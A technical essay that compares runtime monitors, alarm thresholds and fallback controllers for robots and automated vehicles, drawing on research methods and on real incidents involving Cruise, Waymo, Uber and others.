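*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone) gives the example of a delivery drone that navigates a city by camera. If the drone's fallback is to land wherever it is when unfamiliar conditions make its vision software unreliable, the fallback adds a new hazard, because the drone may come down in trees or on a busy road.

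Their remedy keeps a safe landing place within reach throughout the flight. It uses *model predictive control* (MPC), in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again.

1. Engineers set an error limit for the vision software. A larger error counts as a fault.
2. They define a *recovery region*, a set of states in which a simple policy can keep the robot safe indefinitely without the vision software. For the drone, this could be sitting in a field with its motors off.
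3. At each step, the controller makes two plans. One continues the task. The other is an escape plan that leads to the recovery region and uses only sensors that still work if the vision fails. Both must begin with the same action.
4. The robot carries out that shared action. If no alarm fires, the controller makes two new plans.
5. If an alarm fires, the robot follows the rest of its last escape plan and then stays in the recovery region.

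The escape plan has to satisfy

$$R_k\subseteq\mathcal X\quad(k=0,\dots,T),\qquad R_{T+1}\subseteq\mathcal X_R$$

Here $R_k$ contains every state the robot could be in after $k$ steps of the plan, allowing for wind and for vision errors within the limit. $\mathcal X$ is the set of safe states and $\mathcal X_R$ is the recovery region. Because the two plans share their first action, the robot has already taken the first step of its escape plan by the time an alarm can fire. The controller therefore rules out any action that would make the recovery region unreachable.

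In one simulation, a drone had to cross a strip of ground that represented a road. The controller slowed the drone while it could still land on the near side, and crossed once it had a plan for landing on the far side. A comparison controller flew normally and looked for a landing place only after the drone's vision failed, and the drone crashed in the road. Sinha and colleagues assumed perfect fault detection, so the drone crashed because of where it was when its vision failed.

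A real alarm has to infer faults from an anomaly score, which is higher when the camera images look less like the training images. To set its threshold, engineers record the score at the first fault in each of many trial runs. In use, the alarm fires unless the current score is lower than nearly all of those recorded scores. With 99 recorded faults and a risk tolerance of 5%, it stays off only if the new score would rank among the lowest five of the hundred. For a tolerance $\delta$ and $N$ recorded faults, the chance of missing a fault is at most

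$$\delta+\frac{1}{N+1}$$

which is 6% in this example. The bound gets worse if conditions differ from those in the trial runs.

Lowering $\delta$ tightens the threshold, which shouldn't reduce safety in this system because a false alarm starts an escape plan that the controller has already checked. This meets the condition for tightening to do no harm. A false alarm can still lose a lot of work, since the method has no way to resume normal operation afterwards. Engineers can also tighten the trigger by reducing the error limit, so that smaller vision errors count as faults. A larger limit means fewer alarms, but the robot must then keep wider margins in ordinary operation.

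Sinha and colleagues tested the whole system on a simulated aircraft that steered along a runway by camera and braked to a stop when the alarm fired. The vision software had been trained on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, and the test added rain, snow and darkness. They calibrated the alarm on 100 runs and tested it on 900. With a total risk tolerance of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. More than 80% of the runs that ended in a stop would otherwise have failed.

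This result favours early stopping, but the main safety requirement in the test was staying on the runway. In the simulation, a stationary aircraft counted as safe, which it wouldn't be if another aircraft were about to land. The guarantee covers only the hazards that engineers include when they define the recovery region.

### The Cruise robotaxi that stopped and moved again

A stopped car may not stay safe, because other traffic keeps moving. When an automated vehicle has a problem, it aims for a stopped state that engineers call a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, so the remaining risk need not be minimal.

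His subject is a collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped within two seconds. About a twentieth of a second later, it started to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph.

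Cruise (2024) gave its regulators the engineering consultancy Exponent's analysis of the crash. The car's software detected the collision but wrongly located the pedestrian at the side of the car. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side collision triggered a milder response, stopping in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but an error in its map led the software to treat the position as unacceptable, so the car drove on.

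The main fault was therefore in perception, which led to the wrong fallback. The threshold for detecting a collision wasn't the problem, since the detector had already triggered. A more sensitive detector that got the collision's location wrong in the same way would have started the same manoeuvre.

The design of the fallback was also partly to blame. Pulling over gets a damaged car out of traffic, but it's safe only if the software knows where everyone is, and the car had just lost track of a person beside it. Koopman argues that the car should have needed approval from remote staff, who connected while it was already pulling over, before moving again. Staying still would have blocked a lane but been safer wherever the impact had occurred. Cruise later recalled the software on 950 vehicles because, according to the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, it could make them pull over after a collision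 "instead of remaining stationary".

Earlier intervention could have helped at two other points. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided the pedestrian by starting to brake 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in its lane. The car sent the braking command 0.25 seconds before impact. Exponent thought a human driver probably couldn't have stopped in time either. While the car was dragging her, one wheel began to spin 3.8 seconds after impact, but the software didn't register a fault serious enough to stop the car until 5.8 seconds. A tighter threshold for that fault might have shortened the dragging.

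### Waymo's cars at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes also ask remote staff for confirmation and wait for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The requests arrived faster than staff could handle them, and some cars waited at junctions for a reply.

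The cars had few problems for the first few hours. According to a later filing by Waymo (2026), requests rose well above normal at about 5 pm, and the company suspended its service at 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Some of those cars drove on only after a person had checked the junction, so the figure doesn't show that most of the stops were unnecessary. The total also includes cars held up by congestion and other causes unrelated to dark signals.

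Waymo told the state regulator that its stopped cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the company's emergency hotline 31 times, and that emergency workers spent 53 minutes on hold in at least one case.

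The main problems were the threshold for requesting confirmation and the fallback's limited capacity. Perception was a smaller problem, since the cars usually recognised the dark signals. Waymo says it set the confirmation rules "out of an abundance of caution" during early deployment and is now adapting them to its current scale. At a city hearing covered by The Voice of San Francisco, its product director blamed both the size of the power cut and the system's "cautious approach" to dark signals. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

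A threshold that works well for one car can work badly for a fleet. Suppose remote staff can answer ten requests a minute. Most cars wait only briefly if nine requests arrive each minute, but if eleven arrive, the queue grows by one car a minute, and after an hour each new request takes six minutes to reach the front. During a power cut, many cars meet the same unfamiliar situation at once, so their requests arrive together. The stopped cars can then get in each other's way. An article published by Stanford CIS, an internet-law centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that this is hard to resolve when the system treats each car as independent.

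Waymo responded by loosening the trigger for this situation. Staff can now mark an area as having a power cut, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. The company has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests, so that it can respond sooner. The first change means less human checking at junctions where some cars were previously uncertain. It's safer only if the cars usually judge dark junctions correctly on their own. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging, but a person may have approved some of them.

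### Braking for something that isn't there

A car that brakes suddenly for no reason can cause a collision with the vehicle behind. NHTSA has investigated several such cases, with different results.

NHTSA (2026) investigated Tesla cars that slowed suddenly at higher speeds with nothing ahead to brake for. It closed the investigation after reports fell from 45 in 2024 to 19 in 2025 and 3 in early 2026. It found that the cars stayed in their lanes and that the gap to following vehicles didn't shrink enough to cause a collision, and it described the demonstrated hazard as low.

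Automatic emergency braking in Daimler trucks looks more dangerous. NHTSA opened a more detailed investigation in October 2025, after a preliminary one that began in 2023 (NHTSA, *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors*, 2025). The complaint is that the system can misidentify an object and stop the truck, which endangers other drivers. NHTSA had counted 347 reported incidents, including 24 crashes and 13 incidents with injuries.

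Hyundai recalled 421,000 cars in 2026 over unexpected braking, after 376 reports and four accidents. NTD's *Hyundai Recalls 421,000 Cars in US Over Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) describes a long investigation of the camera software.

These look mainly like perception faults. A looser threshold could prevent some false stops, but it could also delay braking for real obstacles. Better object recognition could both reduce false stops and allow earlier braking for real obstacles. The choice of fallback also matters, because a gentle slowdown gives the following driver time to react, which a sudden full stop may not.

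None of these figures shows that automatic braking does more harm than good. They count reported false alarms, not the collisions that braking prevented.

### The second in which Uber's car didn't brake

Fear of false alarms can also make a system dangerous. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the vehicle's data.

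The automated system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, while the car was travelling at 44 mph. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier movements when predicting her path. It therefore predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane, although she was steadily crossing the road.

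At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software finally predicted that she would be in the car's path. This counted as an emergency, which triggered *action suppression*. For one second, or until the human operator took over, the system held off braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The operator got no alert when the delay began, and was looking down at a phone.

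When the second ended, the hardest braking the system was allowed to use could no longer prevent a collision. The software wasn't designed to brake hard only to make a collision less severe, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gently. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The delay was a fault in the trigger, because it required an extra second of evidence when the car had only 1.2 seconds left. But removing the delay might not have been enough, because Uber also limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that braking immediately within those limits would have reduced the impact speed only to 31 to 35 mph. Police found that the car could brake considerably harder, and if it had done so at once, it might have nearly stopped.

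An earlier trigger would have made a much bigger difference. Between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact, the software switched its classification several times between vehicle and unknown object. At the end of that period, the car was still about 50 m away and needed only about 42 m to stop, even within Uber's limits. A rule that started braking when the software couldn't settle on what was ahead could have prevented the collision. It would also have stopped the car for harmless objects with unstable classifications, so its overall value would depend on how common those were.

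The fault in perception came first, but the threshold and the fallback made its effects worse. Uber relied on an operator to intervene in emergencies, but it had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one and rarely checked whether they followed its rules. Volvo's own collision-avoidance features were off, as they were designed to be during automated testing. After the crash, Uber kept an object's tracking history when its classification changed, allowed maximum braking to reduce the severity of a collision, and put a second operator back in each car.

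### Asking for help when no safe action is known

The general argument for caution is that many failures after release happen in situations that differ from those in training, because developers rarely release a system that behaves badly in testing. More varied training helps, but it can't cover everything, and sometimes the training data support several answers. A cleaning robot that has worked only on bare floors can't tell from experience whether a sheet of paper is rubbish or somebody's notes. Constant human supervision would be slow and expensive. It makes more sense for the robot to detect that the situation is unfamiliar, then ask for help or take a safe action, because a short delay is usually less harmful than a mistake that nobody can undo.

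This is a strong argument for tight triggers when the alternative is an irreversible mistake, as in Tempe. But it holds only if a safe action exists and the system can identify it. Mathematical versions of the argument can build in this assumption by giving the agent a helper who answers, or an option, such as doing nothing, that never causes a catastrophe. A real system that asks for help still needs something safe to do while it waits, and Waymo's cars waited by standing at a junction.

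Doing nothing is a good choice for the cleaning robot, because the paper will still be there in ten minutes. It's a worse choice for a truck on a motorway, where a stopped truck's safety depends on other drivers noticing it. If it's unclear whether there is an obstacle ahead, slowing gradually may be safer than continuing at full speed or stopping.

The errors that make caution necessary can also make it harder for a system to identify the safe action. Cruise's software had a safe option, but it misjudged the pedestrian's position and chose a different action. Fallback-Safe MPC reduces this risk by preparing an escape plan while perception is still reliable, then carrying it out without the suspect software. The method still requires dependable backup sensors and an accurate list of hazards.

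A car could follow the same principle by entering a junction only when it has room to leave on the other side. In a long tunnel, there may be nowhere safe to stop for several minutes. The car would need a fallback that can drive it out, or a rule against entering when its perception is already doubtful. Without either, a tighter trigger would only make it stop in the tunnel more often.

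## Ways to intervene earlier without weakening the fallback

A tighter threshold often makes the fallback take over in states it was never trained on. Engineers can train it on those states first, or base the overseer's decision to step in on what the fallback can handle. They can also improve the trigger so that it less often interrupts work that is going well.

### Tightening in small steps

The most direct remedy is to train the fallback with DAgger, starting each run from a state where the task policy would hand over control.

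Much of this training can happen before anyone tightens the threshold. The system behaves the same under either threshold until the tighter one first triggers the fallback, so engineers can keep using the looser one and record where the tighter one would have triggered it.

1. Choose a slightly tighter threshold. Log the states where it would first have fired, while the current threshold stays in force.
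2. Start the fallback from those states in a simulator, and train it on the results together with all its older data. A fallback that learns by imitation also needs an expert to supply the right actions.
3. Measure the catch rate on logged states that were not part of the training. Compare it with the success rate when the overseer waits for the current threshold.
4. If the fallback does at least as well as waiting, adopt the tighter threshold. Log the real handovers, train on those too, and return to step 1.

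The real handovers in step 4 matter because the fallback may return control to the task policy. The task policy then continues from a state the fallback created, so the next handover may happen in a state the first log didn't cover.

Tightening the threshold in small steps limits how much the fallback's failure rate can rise at once. Suppose 5% of handovers at the new threshold start in unfamiliar states and the rest resemble the old ones. Even if the fallback fails in every unfamiliar state, its failure rate per handover rises by at most 5 percentage points. If one large step makes 60% of handovers unfamiliar, the rise could reach 60 points.

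Each new threshold changes the handover distribution, and so does retraining the task policy, so either change calls for a new round.

*SafeFall*'s second training stage used falling states that its predictor had flagged, so it was in effect one round of this procedure at a single threshold. It is good evidence that training on handover states helps, but weaker evidence that repeated rounds can keep up with a threshold that keeps tightening.

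More practice won't help a fallback that lacks the ability to recover. Daneshmand and colleagues suspected this of Ant's controller, which couldn't make forceful corrections. More practice also won't justify a handover in states where the task policy is safer, so step 3 compares the fallback with waiting. That comparison needs many test states. With 200, a measured catch rate of 97% doesn't rule out a true rate of 95%.

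### A trigger based on the fallback's own risk

In RECREG, the fallback's abilities determine when it takes over. The overseer allows an action only if the fallback's risk of failing afterwards is below the limit for that step. If the risk estimates are right, the fallback rarely takes over in a state it can't handle.

As the fallback improves, the permitted region grows, so the overseer intervenes less often under the same risk limit.

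RECREG can still hand over control where waiting would be safer. In the earlier example of a robot crossing a gap, a 6% limit would block the step onto the narrow ledge, even though the task policy would fail there only 1% of the time.

In RECREG, Goodall and Belardinelli also assign every rejected action a value of zero, so the task policy learns to stop proposing it. Their proof requires rewards that are never negative. With negative rewards, a blocked action worth zero could look better than a permitted one that loses points, and the task policy could learn to prefer the blocked action.

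The method has three versions. One uses an exact model of how the world responds to actions, one estimates that model from experience, and one learns the fallback's risk directly. In a small Pac-Man game, the agent had to collect food, worth 1 point, while keeping its chance of meeting a ghost below 1%.

| Version | Games without meeting the ghost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model | 99.7% | 0.995 |
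| Model learned from experience | 98.4% | 0.063 |
| Risk learned directly | 89.4% | 0.912 |

With a learned model, the agent nearly met the safety target but hardly ever got the food. When it learned the risk directly, it usually got the food but ran into the ghost about ten times as often as the target allowed. The game has only 8,124 states, so good risk estimates are likely to be much harder to get for a walking robot or a software agent.

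In simulations of robots that navigate by camera, a version that uses neural networks cut the rate of safety violations from 5.6% to 0.5% on one task and from 8.4% to 0.4% on another, but reward fell by 22% and 57%. RECREG's guarantee for whole episodes doesn't cover these results, because the limit of 1% per step adds up to 1,000% over 1,000 steps.

### Correcting one action at a time

In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) use a fallback that adjusts the task policy's proposed action instead of replacing it with a separate plan. They first build a virtual copy of a robot's workspace from 100 photographs, which takes about 20 minutes. They then run the task policy there about 500 times, with objects moved and noise added. About 40% of these attempts fail, with no risk to the real robot.

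From these attempts, a network learns a safety value $Q(s,a)$. At each moment, a score combines how visible the object is, how familiar the scene looks and how well the gripper is placed for a grasp. The safety value estimates the lowest score that will occur during the rest of the attempt. If it is below zero, the system changes the action in small steps:

$$a\leftarrow a+0.05\,\frac{\nabla_a Q(s,a)}{\lVert\nabla_a Q(s,a)\rVert}$$

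The gradient $\nabla_a Q$ points in the direction that raises the safety value fastest. The adjustment stops when the value reaches zero or after ten steps.

On a real robot arm, this raised the success rate from 25% to 100% when picking up a sweet and from 20% to 100% when moving an object into a bowl. There were 50 attempts per task with the safety system and 50 without. The rates without the safety system are approximate, since 25% of 50 isn't a whole number. Fifty successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%, but the improvement is far too large to be chance.

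An accurate trigger isn't enough if the critic gives little guidance on how to correct an unsafe action. Ahmed and Begum trained a network with the same design as TAIL-Safe's to classify actions as safe or unsafe. It ranked them almost as accurately as TAIL-Safe, with an AUROC of 0.987 against 0.999. But its gradient was nearly flat in 97.4% of unsafe cases, so it gave almost no indication of how to make the action safer. Following the gradient fixed only 6.9% of unsafe actions, compared with 100% for TAIL-Safe. Ahmed and Begum used their own safety value to judge whether an action was fixed, which favours their method, but the flat gradients are still a real weakness of the classifier.

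TAIL-Safe gets its useful gradient from extra training around successful actions. The safety value is highest at the action that worked and falls steadily with distance from it. In a test from 200 unsafe starting states, adding this training to a smoothness constraint raised the recovery rate from 35% to 100%.

The method becomes unreliable when objects are more than 5 cm or 30 degrees from the positions in the demonstrations, because the network has no data there. The virtual copy's predictions about contact can also be too optimistic. It had predicted success in 8% of real grasp failures.

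All of these tests used a threshold of zero. Tightening it would probably do less harm here than in a system where the fallback takes over for long periods, because each correction stays close to what the task policy was about to do. It would still do harm if the safety value wrongly rated a good action as unsafe.

### Treating unfamiliar predictions as dangerous

A critic can give its most confident safety ratings in the situations its training data covers least. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a simulated car. The car's system uses a *world model*, which predicts how camera images will change after an action. The model's training data never showed the car entering one of the danger zones. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove in, the predicted images showed the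 car jumping to a safe place. A critic trained on such predictions would rate the route as safe.

Their remedy trains several networks to predict the next state and measures how much they disagree. The measure separates disagreement caused by missing data from ordinary randomness. If the disagreement $u$ exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$, the method counts the predicted state as a failure, even if it looks harmless:

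$$\ell(s,u)=\min\{\ell_{\text{known}}(s),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\}$$

The first term is negative for failures the model detects, the second is negative for unfamiliar predictions, and $\kappa$ is a positive scaling factor. The critic and the fallback both learn from this combined score, so the fallback learns to avoid unfamiliar states as well as known dangers. This directly addresses covariate shift.

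Seo and colleagues varied the threshold for the simulated car, using training data that contained no failures at all.

| Disagreement threshold | Safe states recognised | Unsafe states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter by 0.3 | 85% | 96% |
| Calibrated | 93% | 95% |
| Looser by 0.3 | 98% | 43% |

Tightening the threshold caught one more percentage point of unsafe states but wrongly flagged another 8% of safe ones. Loosening it missed more than half of the unsafe states. If a team is unsure where to set the threshold, slightly too tight looks much safer than slightly too loose.

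In a harder test, a simulated robot arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack without toppling the top one. The table covers 1,000 starting positions for each method.

| Overseer | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and missing knowledge | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
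| Known failures and all uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| Generally pessimistic critic (COMBO) | 47% | 41% | 12% | 55% |

An overseer that also measured missing knowledge had a third fewer failures than one that watched only for known failures. Including ordinary randomness in the measure left many more tasks unfinished, and the further two-point drop in failures could be due to chance. The pessimistic critic replaced more than half of the robot's actions without preventing any failures overall. Each method changes both the trigger and the fallback, so the table can't show which of the two caused these results.

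The approach assumes that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and meets no new kind of disturbance, so it is better suited to keeping a robot out of unfamiliar situations than to rescuing one already in them. A familiar prediction can also be wrong. Seo and colleagues guarantee only how often the detector flags familiar data, not that the whole system will prevent failures.

### Caution where the critic is uncertain

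A simpler response to missing data is to raise the critic's risk estimates everywhere. This makes the trigger fire more often, and can also hide the differences between good and bad actions. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, try to avoid this with the Uncertain Safety Critic, which is more pessimistic where it has little relevant data. For each training example, it calculates

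$$\tilde u=\log(1+u)\times\big(1+\mathbb 1\{Q_C>\bar Q_C\}\big)$$

Here $u$ measures how strongly the example would change the critic, a sign of how little the critic has learned about similar cases. $Q_C$ is the predicted safety cost, and $\bar Q_C$ is its average over the current batch of examples. The last factor doubles the pessimism when the predicted cost is above average. For the most uncertain examples, the method then creates training targets from similar cases in which the critic's predictions are less uncertain.

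In CarGoal2, a simulated driving task, Bethell and colleagues compared each critic's gradients with the correct ones. The mean squared error was 0.10 for their critic, 0.58 for an ordinary one and 1.95 for one that was pessimistic everywhere. These results fit the *TAIL-Safe* comparison, where a critic could detect danger but its flat gradients did not show how to escape it.

The evidence for fewer violations is weaker. On CarGoal2, the average safety cost was 5.05 with the new critic, 5.28 with the pessimistic one and 5.65 with the ordinary one, but the spread within each group was larger than these differences. On CarButton1, the new critic reduced the cost to 6.01, nearly 40% below that of an agent with no safety constraint. The pessimistic critic reduced it further, to 5.57, but earned less reward. Both exceeded the permitted cost of 5.

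Bethell and colleagues used the critic to train a task policy and did not include a fallback or handover. A recovery policy that follows a critic's gradient could plausibly benefit from a more accurate critic, but that would need a separate test.

### Choosing a false-alarm rate

Risk scores often have no natural scale, so a threshold of 7 may be hard to interpret until engineers know how often ordinary work exceeds it. *Conformal prediction* uses recorded examples to set a threshold so that a chosen error rate holds for new examples of the same kind.

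Suppose a team records 19 successful runs with no interventions and notes the highest alarm score in each. It wants at most 10% of future successful runs to trigger an alarm. The rule is to sort the $N$ scores from lowest to highest and use the one in position

$$\lceil(1-\delta)(N+1)\rceil$$

where $\delta$ is the false-alarm limit. In this case, $0.9\times20=18$. If the two highest scores are 7.1 and 7.9, the 18th is 7.1, and the alarm fires above that. A new successful run is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20 runs. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks 19th or 20th, which has a 10% chance. A limit of 20% would use the 16th score instead, giving a tighter threshold and more alarms.

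Stricter limits need more data. With ten recorded runs, the rule can support a limit of 10%, but a limit of 9% would need an eleventh run.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIPER, which applies this method to robot arms and a mobile robot that learned from demonstrations. One score measures how unfamiliar the camera images are, and the other measures how widely the policy's possible next actions vary. FIPER adds up each score over a short period and raises an alarm only if both totals are too high. It requires 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one, but no examples of failure.

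Römer and colleagues compared three kinds of threshold on five tasks. Detection time is the share of the maximum run length that had passed when FIPER flagged a failing run.

| Threshold | Failures detected | False alarms in successful runs | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Band around the usual score at each moment | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Separate limit for each moment | 91% | 35% | 30% |

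The separate limits gave the best balance of accuracy and early warning, but they don't guarantee a maximum false-alarm rate for the whole run, because every moment is another chance to exceed the limit. The other two types have that guarantee, but their false-alarm rates in the tests were well above the maximums of 1% to 10% that the researchers set. This is probably because the guarantee covers only conditions like those in the recorded runs, while the tests also included successful runs with changed objects and positions.

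Moving from the band to the separate limits has much the same effect as tightening. For a robot that succeeds in 80 of 100 runs, the change would add about four correct alarms and 15 false ones. This improves the overall success rate only if the fallback is at least about four times as likely to rescue a failing run as to ruin a successful one.

FIPER was tested as an alarm, with no fallback to act on it. Its guarantee limits the share of successful runs that set off the alarm. That would still be useful in a full system, because an overseer can't ruin a successful run that it never interrupts. If a 10% limit held, the overseer would interrupt, and so could ruin, at most about 8 of the robot's 80 successes. The guarantee doesn't cover how many failing runs the alarm would catch or how many the fallback would save.

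It also stops applying after the first intervention. The recorded runs show how the scores behave when the task policy works without interruption. Once a fallback moves the arm, the images may look unusual even if nothing is wrong, and the alarm may fire again. To certify what happens next, engineers need recordings of complete interventions. For example, if a fallback succeeds in all 59 of 59 independent takeovers, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 5%, but only for that threshold and that pair of policies.

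Sinha and colleagues' alarm for Fallback-Safe MPC uses recorded faults instead, which limits missed faults.

### Two thresholds instead of one

When a risk score hovers around a single threshold, control can pass back and forth many times. If the threshold is 0.2 and the score goes 0.21, 0.19, 0.22, 0.18, the fallback takes over twice in four steps. Tightening the threshold can make this worse by moving it into the range where the score fluctuates during ordinary work.

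The usual solution is *hysteresis*, which means using a stricter test for returning control than for taking it. If the fallback takes over above 0.2 but keeps control until the score falls below 0.1, the same four readings cause only one handover. Yang and colleagues require the robot to stay clear of the trigger for ten predicted steps, which has a similar effect.

LazyDAgger uses this idea when a human teaches a robot. It predicts how far the robot's action would be from the human's, and calls the human if the difference is too large. While the human is in control, the system can measure the difference directly, and it returns control only when the difference falls below a lower threshold. Hoque and colleagues based ThriftyDAgger's rule for returning control on the same principle. They calculate the burden on the human as

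$$B=C\times(L+I)$$

where $C$ is the number of takeovers, $L$ is the time lost in switching and $I$ is the average length of a takeover. If each switch costs 10 steps, ten takeovers of 3 steps cost 130 steps, while two takeovers of 20 steps cost only 60.

In Hoque and colleagues' user study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while doing a concentration task. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots performed 80% better than with the next best method, the people did 58% better on their own task, and control switched between human and robot less often. ThriftyDAgger differs from other methods in both how it calls for help and how it returns control, so these gains can't be credited to the second threshold alone.

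For an automatic fallback, fewer takeovers mean fewer risky handovers. In the earlier example, ten takeovers with a 2% failure rate gave an 18% chance of at least one failure. Combining them into three longer takeovers would reduce that to 6%, if the longer ones are no riskier. But if the risk grows in proportion to time in control, and the total time stays the same, there is little benefit. Hysteresis therefore suits a fallback that tends to fail during the handover, but long takeovers may be more dangerous than frequent ones if the fallback tends to fail later, while it is in control.

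### Combining the remedies

These methods address different weaknesses, so a team may want several of them. The costs below come from the tests where figures exist.

| Remedy | Data and computing | Cost in use |
|---|---|---|
| Tightening in steps | New handover states and another training run for each threshold | Little extra computing |
| RECREG | A risk estimate for every action; 10,000 simulated futures per check cut the Pac-Man game from about 2,600 steps a second to 27 | Very low reward when the learned model was too cautious |
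| TAIL-Safe | About 500 simulated attempts and three hours of preparation per task | 2.8 milliseconds per action, plus image processing |
| Latent safety filter | 3,000 recorded attempts for the simulated block task, 720 for a real Jenga game | 8% of block tasks unfinished, up from 1% |
| FIPER | 10 to 50 successful runs per task | False alarms in 13% to 35% of successful runs |
| Two thresholds | A second threshold to set | Longer takeovers |

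Changing one part of the system can invalidate another. If engineers retrain the fallback, a critic like RECREG's has to learn the new fallback's risk, or the permitted region will reflect the old fallback's abilities. If they retrain the task policy, they need new successful runs to set FIPER's thresholds. Adding a second threshold makes takeovers longer, so the fallback's training runs have to be longer too.

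Other combinations reduce the work of training the fallback. An overseer that keeps the task policy in familiar states should produce fewer new kinds of handover, so each round of fallback training is smaller. Engineers who know where the fallback is weak can also use that to choose which handover states to collect next.

A sensible order is to retrain the fallback on the states that the next threshold would produce, update the critic, and only then recalibrate the alarm and set the rule for returning control. The complete system then needs a pilot test against the same system at the old threshold, because the guarantees for the separate parts don't cover the combination.

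Some of this is easier with language-model agents, because a team can often save an agent's full context and a copy of its software environment, then replay the same handover many times with different fallbacks. If the agent has already sent an email or moved money, the team can't reset the real world to replay the handover, so it needs a realistic test environment or a fallback that works without undoing anything. Once the system is running, backing off after interventions that cause failures can help, but only if the overseer can tell which failures its interventions caused.
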